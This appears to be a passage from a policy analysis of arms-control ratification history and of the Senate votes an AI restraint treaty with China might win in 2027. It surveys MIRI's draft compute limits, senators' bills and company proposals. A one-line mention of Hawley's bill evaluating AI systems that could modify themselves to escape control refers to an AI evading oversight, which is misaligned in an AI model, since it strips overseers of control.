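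Neither understanding limits the development of more capable AI, as an AI restraint treaty would. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted regulations. But at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, he had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". On November 16, days before Bessent described the understanding, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Bessent said the understanding would not affect the competition between the two countries.

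Congress may have trouble finding out exactly what Trump agreed to. A senior member of either foreign affairs committee could ask in writing for the terms of the Shenzhen understanding, but the administration could reply that the understanding falls under the exclusion for military instruments or that there is no text to send.

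## What the votes from 1963 to 2010 show about cost and party

The Senate voted on nine of the ten treaties below and approved eight. "Other party in favor" is the share of yes votes among those cast by senators from the party that did not hold the White House at the time.

| Treaty | President's party | Senate majority | Signed | Senate vote | Months between | Result | Other party in favor | Main concession |
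|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban | Democratic | Democratic | Aug 5, 1963 | Sept 24, 1963 | 2 | 80 to 19 | 76% | Four safeguards |
| ABM | Republican | Democratic | May 26, 1972 | Aug 3, 1972 | 2 | 88 to 2 | 98% | Trident and the B-1, which Nixon wanted anyway |
| SALT II | Democratic | Democratic | June 18, 1979 | None | None | No vote | None | The MX missile and a larger defense budget |
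| INF | Republican | Democratic | Dec 8, 1987 | May 27, 1988 | 6 | 93 to 5 | 98% | Presidents held to the meaning given to the Senate |
| START I | Republican | Democratic | July 31, 1991 | Oct 1, 1992 | 14 | 93 to 6 | 98% | No prominent one |
| START II | Republican, then Democratic | Republican | Jan 3, 1993 | Jan 26, 1996 | 37 | 87 to 4 | 91% | Limits on cutting before Russia did |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Republican, then Democratic | Republican | Jan 13, 1993 | Apr 24, 1997 | 51 | 74 to 26 | 53% | 28 conditions and a State Department merger |
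| Comprehensive Test Ban | Democratic | Republican | Sept 24, 1996 | Oct 13, 1999 | 37 | 48 to 51 | 7% | Six safeguards |
| Moscow Treaty | Republican | Republican | May 24, 2002 | Mar 6, 2003 | 9 | 95 to 0 | 100% | None |
| New START | Democratic | Democratic | Apr 8, 2010 | Dec 22, 2010 | 8 | 71 to 26 | 33% | An $85 billion plan for the weapons complex, mostly existing spending |

Most of the party shares come from Kreps and colleagues, whose list covers only agreements with Moscow and so omits the Chemical Weapons Convention. They date some votes by the year the treaty took effect, so several dates above differ from theirs.

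### Opposition and delay

Opposition rose and fell between 1963 and 2010. Nineteen senators voted against the test ban in 1963, and 15 voted against the Nonproliferation Treaty in 1969. From 1972 to 1996, no treaty in the table drew more than six no votes. The last four treaties drew 26, 51, 0 and 26.

Opposition varied more with the president's party than with the date of the vote. The four treaties voted on under Republican presidents drew an average of about three votes against, and the five under Democrats about 25. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, had signed two of those five. If we count each treaty by the president who signed it, the averages are about seven for Republicans and 32 for Democrats.

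The delays follow a different pattern. The longest came in the 1990s, and the two most recent treaties each took less than ten months. A long wait does not reliably mean that many senators object. START II waited 37 months, by the dates in Voteview's *104th Congress > Senate > Vote 619* (1996), and four senators voted against it. A 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests waited 16 years, until the two governments had agreed on better verification. The Senate then approved it 98 to 0.

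Some of the delay came from outside the Senate. Clinton took ten months to send the Senate the chemical weapons convention and a year to send it the test ban. START I had to wait until four former Soviet republics with long-range nuclear weapons on their territory agreed to take on its obligations.

### The Moscow Treaty

President George W. Bush and Russian President Vladimir Putin signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, usually called the Moscow Treaty, after about five months of negotiation. Each country would cut its deployed long-range warheads from about 6,000 to between 1,700 and 2,200 by 2012, according to Kucia's *Senate Endorses Nuclear Reductions Treaty; Duma Delays*.

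The treaty did not require either side to destroy any warheads. It had no inspections of its own and relied on those under START I, which would expire three years before the 2012 deadline. John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, called it "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered".

The administration answered that no earlier treaty on long-range weapons had required their permanent destruction, that the START I inspections were sufficient, and that relations with Russia were improving. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty.

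Democrats tried to strengthen the Senate's terms for approving the Moscow Treaty. The Acronym Institute's *US Senate Approves Moscow Treaty, March 6* reports that senators rejected, by 50 to 44, an amendment requiring their approval before the United States could withdraw. John Kerry's proposal on verification failed by 50 to 45, after Joseph Biden joined Richard Lugar in opposing any amendment. Democrats still voted for the treaty. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 108th Congress* (2003) shows 95 in favor, none against and five not voting.

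Kreps and colleagues explain that doves preferred a modest treaty to none. Hawks had little reason to object, because a president they trusted had negotiated it and it let the United States store its warheads. Bush therefore did not need to offer anyone a new weapon or a larger budget.

### How the ratification-premium model works

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz built a mathematical model to explain why a president like Bush pays so little for approval while a president like Carter pays so much. It has four players:

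- The president knows whether the other country can be trusted and proposes a treaty.
- The other country accepts if the American cuts are large enough.
- The endorser, a senator who specializes in defense, has the same information as the president and decides whether to back the treaty.
- The pivotal senator, whose vote completes the two-thirds, lacks that information and votes last.

The players differ in how hawkish they are. In the model, a politician's satisfaction with military spending is

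(1 − m) + g × m ÷ (m + f)

where m is the share of national resources that the United States gives to its military, f is the other country's share, and g measures hawkishness. The first part falls as military spending takes resources from everything else. The second part rises as the United States becomes stronger relative to its rival, and a hawk, with a higher g, gives it more weight.

An example with invented numbers shows why reputation matters. Suppose the United States spends 20 percent and its rival 10 percent. A hawk with a g of 0.9 would keep spending 20 percent if the rival stayed at 10, but would prefer about 16 percent if the rival actually fell to 5. A dove with a g of 0.4 would prefer 10 percent even if the rival did not cut.

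The hawk would therefore sign only if the rival was likely to comply, so the pivotal senator can treat the signature as evidence that the treaty is safe. The dove might sign either way, so the dove's signature is much weaker evidence. The model sorts presidents as follows.

| President | Position on cuts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | Will not accept the smallest cuts the other country demands | No treaty |
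| Moderate hawk or moderate | Would sign only if the other country will comply | The Senate approves without needing an endorser |
| Moderate dove | Wants deeper cuts than the pivotal senator will accept, but would not make even that senator's maximum if the other country would cheat | Proposes the senator's maximum, and the Senate approves |
| Dove | Would make the senator's maximum cuts even if the other country would cheat | Needs an endorser to be sure of approval |

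A dove can still win ratification because the endorser knows whether the treaty is safe and the pivotal senator does not. The model assumes that the endorser would never back an unsafe treaty without getting something in return, so other senators can take an endorsement as a sign that the treaty is safe.

But defense specialists tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues, so a specialist asked to endorse a treaty may refuse to back cuts that the pivotal senator would accept if sure of the facts. The president can then propose smaller cuts that the specialist will support, or propose deeper ones and risk defeat. Without the endorsement, the pivotal senator has to reject some good treaties, because a dovish president who knew that every treaty would pass would also submit bad ones.

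A side-payment lets the president keep the deeper cuts. The president gives the endorser something valuable, most plausibly more military spending in an area the treaty does not cover, and the endorser backs the treaty.

In the model, an endorsement the president has bought is still credible, because the endorser would demand a higher price for an unsafe treaty and the pivotal senator can see what the president paid. Paying the pivotal senator directly would cost more. That senator can't tell a safe treaty from an unsafe one, so the president would have to offer more than a president with an unsafe treaty would be willing to pay.

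The ratification premium is how much more a dovish president must concede than a hawkish one to win an endorsement. It grows with the depth of the arms cuts, the endorser's hawkishness, and how much the endorser's party gains if the president loses. A president may decide that the concessions are too great and risk a vote without making them.

Some of the model's assumptions favor the bargain. The model assumes that the treaty and the payment take effect together or not at all, but part of the money promised for New START did not arrive on schedule. It also assumes that the other country does not react to the payment. Kreps and colleagues defend this by noting that Moscow seems not to have objected to the increases Carter and Obama offered.

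### The two pairs of cases

Kreps and colleagues list 15 agreements with Moscow, and the approval rate does not differ significantly between Republican and Democratic presidents. To see what presidents had to give up for approval, the researchers studied two pairs of agreements limiting long-range nuclear weapons, with one president from each party in each pair. The Cold War pair is Nixon's SALT I and Carter's SALT II, and the pair from the years after September 11, 2001, is Bush's Moscow Treaty and Obama's New START.

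The study found the expected difference in both pairs of presidents. Nixon's concessions went largely to skeptics in his own administration, while Carter had to bargain with Sam Nunn even after satisfying the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Bush made no concessions comparable to those Obama offered for New START. When Jon Kyl withdrew his support, Obama turned to Bob Corker for an endorsement.

Interviews and statements from 2010 support the part of the argument about reputation. Michael McFaul, who worked on Russia at the White House, told Kreps that Bush could have relied on "trust us", while legislators doubted that Obama had made the best deal he could. Senator Jeff Sessions, an Alabama Republican, argued that a president who wanted a world without nuclear weapons would negotiate poorly. These remarks reflect the model's logic more directly than a vote count does, although an opponent with partisan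 motives could have made the same argument.

Nunn fits the model less well. Kreps and colleagues place politicians on a left-right scale derived mainly from roll-call votes, and Nunn falls slightly to the left of the pivotal senator. In the model, an endorser in that position backs a safe treaty without getting anything in return. The mismatch probably arises because the scale measures general ideology and Nunn was more hawkish on defense than on other subjects. If so, the scale is a rough way to test a theory about hawks and doves.

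The two cases in each pair also differed in ways that made the Democrat's task harder. Only New START brought a new inspection system, which gave senators more to question. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, whereas relations with Moscow were good in 2002. SALT II followed years of Soviet military growth that Nixon had not had to explain. The model therefore cannot explain the whole difference in what ratification required of each president.

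### Polarization, content, events and leadership

Carrie Lee's *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019) attributes the opposition to New START mainly to polarization and electoral politics, based on historical evidence and estimates of senators' ideological positions. She argues that holding the vote after the November 2010 elections gave a few moderate Republicans enough political cover to support the treaty. The Foreign Relations Committee had approved it 14 to 4 in September, when PBS reported that it was unclear whether the full Senate would vote that year.

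Other Senate business on arms control also became more partisan. Marco Rubio opposed the nomination of Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START. *Rubio vs Gottemoeller* (Bergstrom, 2014) describes his opposition as a departure from a time of serious bipartisan debate on nuclear matters.

The Moscow Treaty won every vote in 2003, four years after a bitterly partisan defeat of the test ban, so polarization alone cannot explain its result. Polarization seems to matter most when a Democrat is president. Kreps and colleagues would expect this, because polarization moves the pivotal senator further from a Democratic president and gives the opposition more to gain from defeating the treaty. In their model, a mildly hawkish senator with a strong partisan motive behaves exactly like a more hawkish senator with none. We therefore can't tell from the vote totals whether Republicans distrusted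 Obama's judgment or wanted him to lose.

Krepon of the Stimson Center pointed to senators' careers as a motive in 2010. Only four Republicans likely to be on the ballot in 2012 voted for New START. Side-payments would do little to win over a senator who mainly feared a primary challenge, unless the senator could present the money to voters as a victory.

The treaties' content is harder to separate from the president's party. The test ban and New START both met strong opposition under Democrats, although only the test ban was permanent. START II required deeper cuts than New START, and 91 percent of Republicans supported it while Clinton was president. Bush had signed it, which may have reassured them in the way the model predicts. The chemical convention, which Bush had also signed, won 53 percent of Republicans, and Clinton's own test ban won 7 percent. Reputation could explain that order,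 but content could explain it equally well, because the test ban also required more of the American military.

Outside events clearly mattered to SALT II. Kreps and colleagues treat the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan as raising the Senate's demands beyond what Carter could meet. This is reasonable, but it makes the model hard to disprove. Unless somebody can measure those demands independently, the model can fit any vote by assuming that the president met them if the treaty passed and fell short if it failed.

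Bower puts more weight on the president's leadership and finding a respected senator to build a coalition. Republican support collapsed between the chemical convention and the test ban, under the same president and the same Senate majority, which suggests that neither party nor polarization is the whole explanation. But those two votes cannot show whether leadership or content mattered more, because the test ban had both the weaker campaign and the more demanding terms.

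### What larger studies found

Statistical studies can include many more treaties, but most of those treaties have little to do with nuclear weapons. Kelley and Pevehouse assembled 352 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed and that needed Senate consent, with data from 1967 to 2011. Presidents had sent the Senate 320 of them, after an average wait of 1.8 years. The Senate then took an average of two years to approve a treaty, and in one case 41 years. About three-quarters of the signed treaties were ratified.

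*An opportunity cost theory of US treaty behavior* explains the delays by the value of the Senate's time. A treaty competes for that time with domestic bills that voters care about more, so leaders may leave it waiting even when it has enough support. A draft of the study cites the Law of the Sea convention, which never came to a vote even though, by one count, more than two-thirds of the Senate supported it. The statistical analysis supported the idea that these opportunity costs slow treaties.

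One consequence is that a popular president with large majorities may send fewer treaties to the Senate, because that president has better uses for the time. Kelley and Pevehouse also reason that domestic legislation stalls as a presidential election approaches, which leaves more room for treaties. The Senate approved an average of 8.5 multilateral treaties in presidential election years, 5.5 in midterm years and 4.2 in other years.

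The arms control votes loosely fit this finding. Four of the nine votes in the table were in presidential election years (1972, 1988, 1992 and 1996), and all four treaties passed easily. But leaders may have kept contested treaties off the floor in those years, as they did with the chemical convention in September 1996. The study also excludes bilateral treaties, such as SALT II, the INF Treaty and New START, so it is better evidence about delay in general than about bargaining with Moscow.

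Jeong, who studied whether constituents' opinions influenced votes on arms control, reports that DeLaet and Scott (2006) and Peake, Krutz and Hughes (2012) both found partisanship increasingly important in how senators voted. DeLaet and Scott covered arms control votes from 1960 to 2001, before the Moscow Treaty. Auerswald and Maltzman (2003), cited in Kelley and Pevehouse's draft, found that more conservative Senates and pivotal senators systematically used their right to add reservations.

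But conditions are common even on treaties that arouse little controversy. Between 1993 and 2000, Clinton sent the Senate 40 global treaties on all subjects. By the end of 2002 it had approved 31, 24 of them with conditions, according to figures Bower cites. A list of conditions is therefore weak evidence that a president had to concede more because he was a dove. How much the president gave up by accepting each condition matters more, and none of these studies measures it.

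### How far to trust the pattern

Nine votes are too few to separate the influence of party from that of content, timing and events. The only outright defeat in the table came under a Democratic president whom the House had recently impeached. Without that vote, the average number of no votes under Democratic presidents falls from about 25 to 19, which is still about six times the Republican average. The defeat therefore explains only part of the gap.

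The record also leaves out treaties that presidents never submitted because they expected to lose. Kelley and Pevehouse's sample includes 32 treaties that the United States signed but presidents never sent to the Senate. Peake, Krutz and Hughes (2012) found in *President Obama, the Senate, and the Polarized Politics of Treaty Making* that Obama used treaties far less often in his first three years than earlier presidents did, but made executive agreements at a similar rate. If Democrats hold back their riskiest treaties more often than Republicans do, the votes understate the Democrats' disadvantage. Nobody can count the agreements that negotiators weakened or abandoned before signing because they expected the Senate to object.

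In 1963, 11 Democrats voted against a Democratic president's treaty, and in 1979 Carter's hardest bargaining was with Democrats such as Jackson and Nunn. In 2010 every Democrat supported New START. A Democratic president no longer has to win over many hawks in the same party, but the remaining votes must come from Republicans who gain politically if the treaty fails. Evidence from the 1970s about what a hawkish senator would accept may therefore make today's bargaining look easier than it is.

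The link between a president's party and the number of no votes is the finding least weakened by these limits. It holds whether we count the president who signed a treaty or the one in office at the vote, and Kreps and colleagues found a matching party difference in what presidents conceded. This gives a Democratic president a reason to plan for concessions before signing, though we can't tell from the record how much each vote would require.

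The chemical convention also shows that a Democratic president facing a Republican Senate majority can win the votes of more than half its members, at least after months of negotiation and with an industry's support. Kreps and colleagues caution that arms control usually involves few interest groups, so their model applies less well to subjects where companies lobby heavily, as they would on AI.

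The advantage of a Republican president is easy to overstate. The Moscow Treaty is the only one in the table that came to a vote under a Republican president after 1992, and it required no new inspections and no permanent destruction of weapons. Its 95 votes show that a hawkish president can win approval for modest limits that require the US to give up almost nothing. They are much weaker evidence that a Republican could win 67 votes today for a treaty that opened American facilities to foreign inspectors.

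## Who would have to vote for an AI restraint treaty in 2027

Democrats won control of the Senate on November 3, 2026. Mary Peltola won the Alaska race two weeks later, and CBS News' *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (2026) reported that Democrats would hold 56 seats and Republicans 44. The 56 include independents who sit with the Democrats, such as Bernie Sanders of Vermont. The new Senate convenes in January 2027.

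Only a president can send the Senate a treaty, and Donald Trump's term runs until January 2029. Any vote count for this Senate therefore assumes that Trump has signed an AI restraint treaty with China, which he has shown little interest in doing. A Republican president would then be asking a Democratic Senate for its consent, the reverse of Clinton's situation in 1997 and 1999.

### A narrow treaty and a broad one

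The number of votes a treaty could win depends on what it restricts. A narrow treaty might follow a letter that 17 Democratic senators sent Trump on September 23, 2026, the day before his Washington summit with Xi Jinping. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* quotes the letter's list of subjects: standards for developing and testing models, monitoring, human control over autonomous systems, and technical means of checking compliance. A treaty could turn that list into obligations and require each government to warn the other of serious incidents. Companies could still train larger models if they tested them.

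The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a much broader treaty. MIRI believes that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, and its November 2025 draft would ban developing such systems. The United States and China would join first and other countries later. MIRI's *Summary* sets the main limits by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

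| Activity | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²² operations | The trainer reports it, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Any training above 10²⁴ operations | Banned, apart from authorized special cases such as medical models |
| Clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips | Owners must move them to monitored facilities |

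The H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach the monitoring level and about five years to reach the banned level, so a laboratory that respected the limit on clusters would be very unlikely to break the training ban by accident.

These limits would also restrict systems well below today's most advanced. By 2025, about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, had used more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the proposed maximum. A cluster of 16 chips, about as many as a well-funded university laboratory owns, cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Senators would therefore hear objections from universities in their own states as well as from a few companies in California.

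MIRI's draft would also restrict research on more efficient training methods and better AI chips. This would close the gap left by a cap on computing power, but governments would then control what scientists may study and share. In the United States, that would raise free speech questions that missile treaties did not. A council of the US and Chinese governments would have to agree unanimously on major decisions, so either government could block a change the other wanted. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, twice as long as under the ABM and INF treaties, but would have to cooperate with steps to stop it from pursuing superintelligence afterwards. As a last resort, the draft permits cyber or military action against anyone trying to build superintelligence.

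MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this at once. It describes a path that starts with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then adds communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, and only later reaches binding limits. A narrow treaty could be an early step, but it could also make a broad treaty less likely if senators decided they had dealt with the problem.

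### The count

Approval takes 67 votes if every senator votes. The table shows how many Republican votes a treaty would need for a given number of Democratic defections, and how many an ordinary bill would need to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster.

| Democrats voting no | Republicans needed for a treaty | Share of the 44 Republicans | Republicans needed for a bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 25% | 4 |
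| 5 | 16 | 36% | 9 |
| 10 | 21 | 48% | 14 |

A third of the Republicans who voted on New START in 2010 supported it. An AI restraint treaty could pass in 2027 with a smaller share of Republicans if every Democrat voted for it, but if ten Democrats opposed it, it would need almost the share that the Chemical Weapons Convention won in 1997 after months of bargaining. The test ban treaty failed in 1999 with the support of 7 percent of Republicans, which would not be enough in the 2027 Senate either.

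Before the election, a united Democratic caucus of 47 would have needed 20 Republicans, so the nine seats that Democrats gained greatly help any treaty they support. But Financial Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) lists some of those victories in the conservative states of Iowa, Kansas, South Carolina and Texas, where a new senator may hesitate to restrict an American industry for an agreement with China. According to CityNews' *Democrats win U.S. Senate, ending Republican dominance* (2026), voters were angry about high prices, the war in Iran and corruption, so the results are weak evidence of what these senators' supporters want on AI.

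Few Republicans in the new Senate have ever broken with most of their party to support an arms control treaty. Of the 13 who voted for New START, Lisa Murkowski of Alaska is probably the only one left. Susan Collins of Maine, another of the 13, lost her seat to a Democrat in November. Her defeat removes a Republican who could have told colleagues how she had defended such a vote at home, though it doesn't make 67 votes harder to reach.

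Democrats would have more control over conditions than over approval. Conditions pass by simple majority, so the party could lose five Democratic votes and still defeat any Republican proposal designed to make China reject the treaty. It could also attach demands that Trump or China disliked.

An ordinary law, whether it approved an agreement or set rules, would be easier to pass than a treaty only if Trump were willing to sign it. It would need 60 votes in the Senate rather than 67, and the House should be no obstacle, since Democrats had a projected 231 of its 435 seats with some races still uncalled. But Trump vowed on election night to veto Democratic legislation, and overriding a veto would take as many senators as a treaty, plus about 290 votes in the House.

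### Rules at home and an agreement with China

Senators who want to regulate AI companies do not necessarily want a treaty, and some senators who favor talks with China do not want to slow American companies. The table therefore treats domestic regulation and international agreement as separate questions.

| Senators | What they did | AI rules at home | An agreement with China |
|---|---|---|---|
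| Chris Van Hollen and 16 other Democrats | Letter to Trump, September 2026 | For stronger safeguards | For a formal agreement |
| Bernie Sanders, independent | Bill to ban superintelligence | For a ban and a pause | For a ban on superintelligence |
| Chuck Schumer, Democrat | Demand for tighter chip controls | Not addressed | Could make one harder to negotiate |
| John Kennedy, Republican | Bill requiring an emergency shutdown | For one specific rule | Not addressed |
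| Josh Hawley, Republican | Bill to evaluate AI risks | For federal evaluation | Not addressed |
| Rand Paul, Republican | Objection to Kennedy's bill | For study first | Not addressed |
| Steve Daines, Republican | Praise for the summit | Not addressed | For talks, with the US staying ahead |
| Three Democrats and three Republicans | Resolution on American AI dominance, November 2025 | Not addressed | Opposed to giving up the lead |

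The September letter is the clearest evidence of support for a treaty. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* reports that the signers asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing the most advanced systems. They compared the task with nuclear negotiations between Washington and Moscow and treated verification as central. They also wanted the US to pursue domestic safeguards without waiting for Beijing. The signers included Elizabeth Warren, Tammy Duckworth, Ben Ray Luján and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee.

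Still, the 17 signers were only a little over a third of the Democratic caucus at the time. Some of the others may not have been asked, or may have disliked the mention of a pause. Asking a president to consider an idea is also much easier than voting for a finished treaty that provides for Chinese inspectors. The letter is good evidence that these senators would support a narrow treaty, but weaker evidence that they would support MIRI's draft.

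Sanders has gone furthest. He and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Their summary of the bill defines superintelligence partly as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Individuals who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison, and companies the "corporate death penalty".

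That definition would be hard to use in a treaty. Inspectors can count chips and estimate how many operations a training run used, but rival governments could argue for years about whether a model matched human performance. The bill also directs the government to seek international agreements, but the American ban would not depend on them. Casar acknowledged to reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an agreement abroad, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A senator who shares that objection might oppose the bill but still vote for a treaty that also bound China.

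On December 2 Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. The speech had no legal effect because only the president can formally declare an emergency (Gioino 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). His bill had not moved since it went to the Commerce Committee in September, and he plans to introduce it again in January. He is due to chair the committee on health, education and labor, where he can hold hearings on AI, but he will not control the Commerce Committee's agenda.

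Schumer, the Democratic leader, would probably decide whether a treaty reached the floor. Before the summit he pressed Trump to restrict China's access to advanced American chips and chipmaking equipment. Such restrictions could help a treaty in one way, since inspectors would have less to monitor if China had fewer chips. But China might demand easier access to chips in return for accepting limits, and Democrats who followed Schumer would then have a reason to vote no.

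The resolution on AI dominance shows that senators from both parties want to stay ahead of China. BillTrack50's *US SRes490* (2025) lists its sponsors as Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Jeanne Shaheen and Republicans Tom Cotton, David McCormick and Roger Wicker. The resolution supports limiting chip exports to China and developing powerful models in the United States. The Senate referred it to the Foreign Relations Committee, which would also receive a treaty. Shaheen is retiring, and the resolution would not bind the other sponsors. They could accept shared testing standards without contradicting it, but under MIRI's draft the United States would give up the lead they wanted to preserve.

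### Where 11 Republicans might come from

Some Republicans want legal controls on AI. In September, Senator Kennedy of Louisiana asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that the bill would require every advanced model sold in the country to have a shutdown mechanism operated by the company. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected that the requirement might cover search engines and medical software. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the danger, but Kennedy refused because he thought another study would waste time.

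Paul's objection stopped the fast procedure. It shows that even a modest rule divides Republicans, but not how the whole Senate would have voted. A treaty that covered only models above a stated amount of computing power could meet Paul's complaint better than Kennedy's bill did, though he might object to its inspectors.

Senator Hawley of Missouri introduced a bill in September 2025 to have the federal government evaluate advanced AI. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025), the program would look especially at systems that could operate alone for long periods, match human cognition across most fields, and modify themselves to escape control. Hawley takes seriously the danger that a broad treaty would address. But his bill deals with American companies, and a senator who believes AI is dangerous may conclude for that very reason that the United States must develop advanced AI before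 China does.

Daines, from Montana, came closest to endorsing cooperation with Beijing. After the summit, IANS reported, he said it was very important that Trump and Xi were working constructively and added, "It's very important that we continue to lead." His seat was on the ballot in November, so his remarks are better evidence of how a Republican might defend Trump's diplomacy than of a particular vote in 2027. They suggest he could support incident warnings and testing rules, which would preserve the American lead.

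None of these Republican actions amounts to support for binding limits shared with China, but Murkowski, Kennedy and Hawley are reasonable senators to approach first. With their three votes and united Democratic support, a treaty would still need eight more Republicans. A bill would need one more, though it would have to resemble Kennedy's bill much more than Sanders's.

### Would Trump's signature bring the votes?

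Trump has argued against the kind of restraint the broad treaty requires. At the United Nations in September, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, said "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and promised to keep the American lead over China. His administration has preferred the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House on September 29. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on December 3 to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. Senators who wanted to avoid a treaty could say the accord was already dealing with the problem.

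If Trump did change his mind, he would probably avoid the ratification premium because of his record. He has described AI as a race that one country will win, so his support for a treaty that slowed it would be persuasive. Republicans in Congress have also supported much of his agenda, and few would want to oppose him on an agreement he had negotiated in person.

Trump's advantage would be smaller than George W. Bush's in 2003. The Moscow Treaty added no inspections, whereas either AI treaty would need a way to check American companies. Trump's reputation as a hawk on China is also less secure. The Straits Times' *US Democrats criticise lavish Trump-Xi summit as lacking substance* reports that some Republicans used the summit to call on him to release security funds for Taiwan. Democrats criticized him for loosening restrictions on chip sales to China. If Republicans saw an AI treaty as another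 concession to Xi, Trump's signature would reassure them less.

Trump could reach 67 votes with a different mix of senators from the one a Democratic president would need.

| Republicans in favor | Democrats needed |
|---|---|
| 44 | 23 |
| 33 | 34 |
| 22 | 45 |
| 11 | 56 |

If every Republican senator voted for the treaty, Trump would need 23 Democrats, six more than signed the September letter. If a quarter of the Republicans voted against it, he would need 34, or about three-fifths of the Democrats.

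Democrats would have reasons both to support and to oppose an AI treaty. Every Democrat who voted on the Moscow Treaty supported it, although many thought it weak. The senators who asked Trump for an AI agreement would find it awkward to reject one. But at least 19 members of the caucus signed a statement criticizing the summit, partly for its lack of substance on AI. Ron Wyden of Oregon said Trump was "giving away the store to China". After the election Schumer promised "legislative razor wire" against the president, according to CBS News' *2026 Senate midterm election results as Democrats win control* (2026). Many Democrats would also not want to give Trump a diplomatic success before the 2028 election.

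Democrats who distrust Trump would probably still accept a narrow treaty, because it would give them much of what their colleagues had asked for and they could add conditions by majority vote. Their distrust matters more when they must rely on him to carry out the terms. They could fairly ask whether an administration that opposed regulating AI companies would inspect them seriously. Some might want a law setting the rules before they voted for the treaty, and Trump would have to sign that law too.

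The broad treaty would require both parties to change their positions substantially. Trump would have to accept a permanent ban on what he calls the prize, the sponsors of the dominance resolution would have to give up their goal, and senators from both parties would have to let Chinese inspectors help decide which American training runs could proceed. Nobody has published a count of how many senators support these terms. Judging by public positions, it is hard to identify even 30 who clearly do, let alone the 67 needed.

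A Democratic president could not submit a treaty before January 2029, and by then another election will have changed the Senate. If the seats stayed at 56 to 44, that president would need at least 11 Republican votes and would probably have to make extra concessions to win ratification that Trump could avoid making.

### Companies that ask for limits

AI companies would affect these votes, and on November 30, 2026 several of their leaders asked for limits on the industry. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he also suggested letting the government block training or releases.

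Anthropic has adopted part of this on its own. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that it postponed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors. The voluntary wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. This fits his argument that a company that slows down alone loses ground, but it also shows how little a company will give up without that law. Smaller research projects continued during the postponement, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public on November 19, so its managers now have many more investors who may dislike delay.

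Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities and having companies prove their safeguards before each new threshold. Their proposal would regulate the development of superintelligence, which MIRI's draft would block. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on human control of AI. His position is the closest of the three to support for a treaty, but a principle of human control would commit governments to much less than a limit on training would.

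The companies' support would therefore be most useful for a narrow treaty. Testing rules that applied in both countries would stop a competitor from gaining by skipping the tests. The chemical industry had a similar interest in 1997, but it also stood to lose trade if the United States stayed out. Staying out of either AI treaty described here would not clearly lead to such a loss. Under the broad treaty, companies could not train the larger models that their investors expect.

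It is also unclear how far the companies agree. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared recent statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found a variety of proposals without clear rules. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. That argument may appeal to Republicans who distrust the big AI companies, and Sacks can make it directly to the president, whose signature a treaty needs.

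Employees have asked for something closer to an agreement. In July, 1,171 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research, but does not ask for a halt. In a Senate debate, the signers would be useful for their technical knowledge, because senators will want to hear from people who understand the models and do not speak for a company's management. One expert's doubts at a hearing can matter more than many signatures, as the testimony of the weapons laboratory directors showed in 1999.

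Besides making public statements, the companies lobby and contribute to campaigns, and a company can call for regulation in general while working against each particular bill. In his December speech, Sanders urged Congress to stand up to "hundreds of millions of dollars in campaign contributions and lobbying efforts" from large technology companies. Sanders is an opponent of these companies, and his description does not separate those that want stricter rules from those that want none. But senators will judge the industry partly by what its lobbyists request in private and which candidates its money supports.

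### The military and the public

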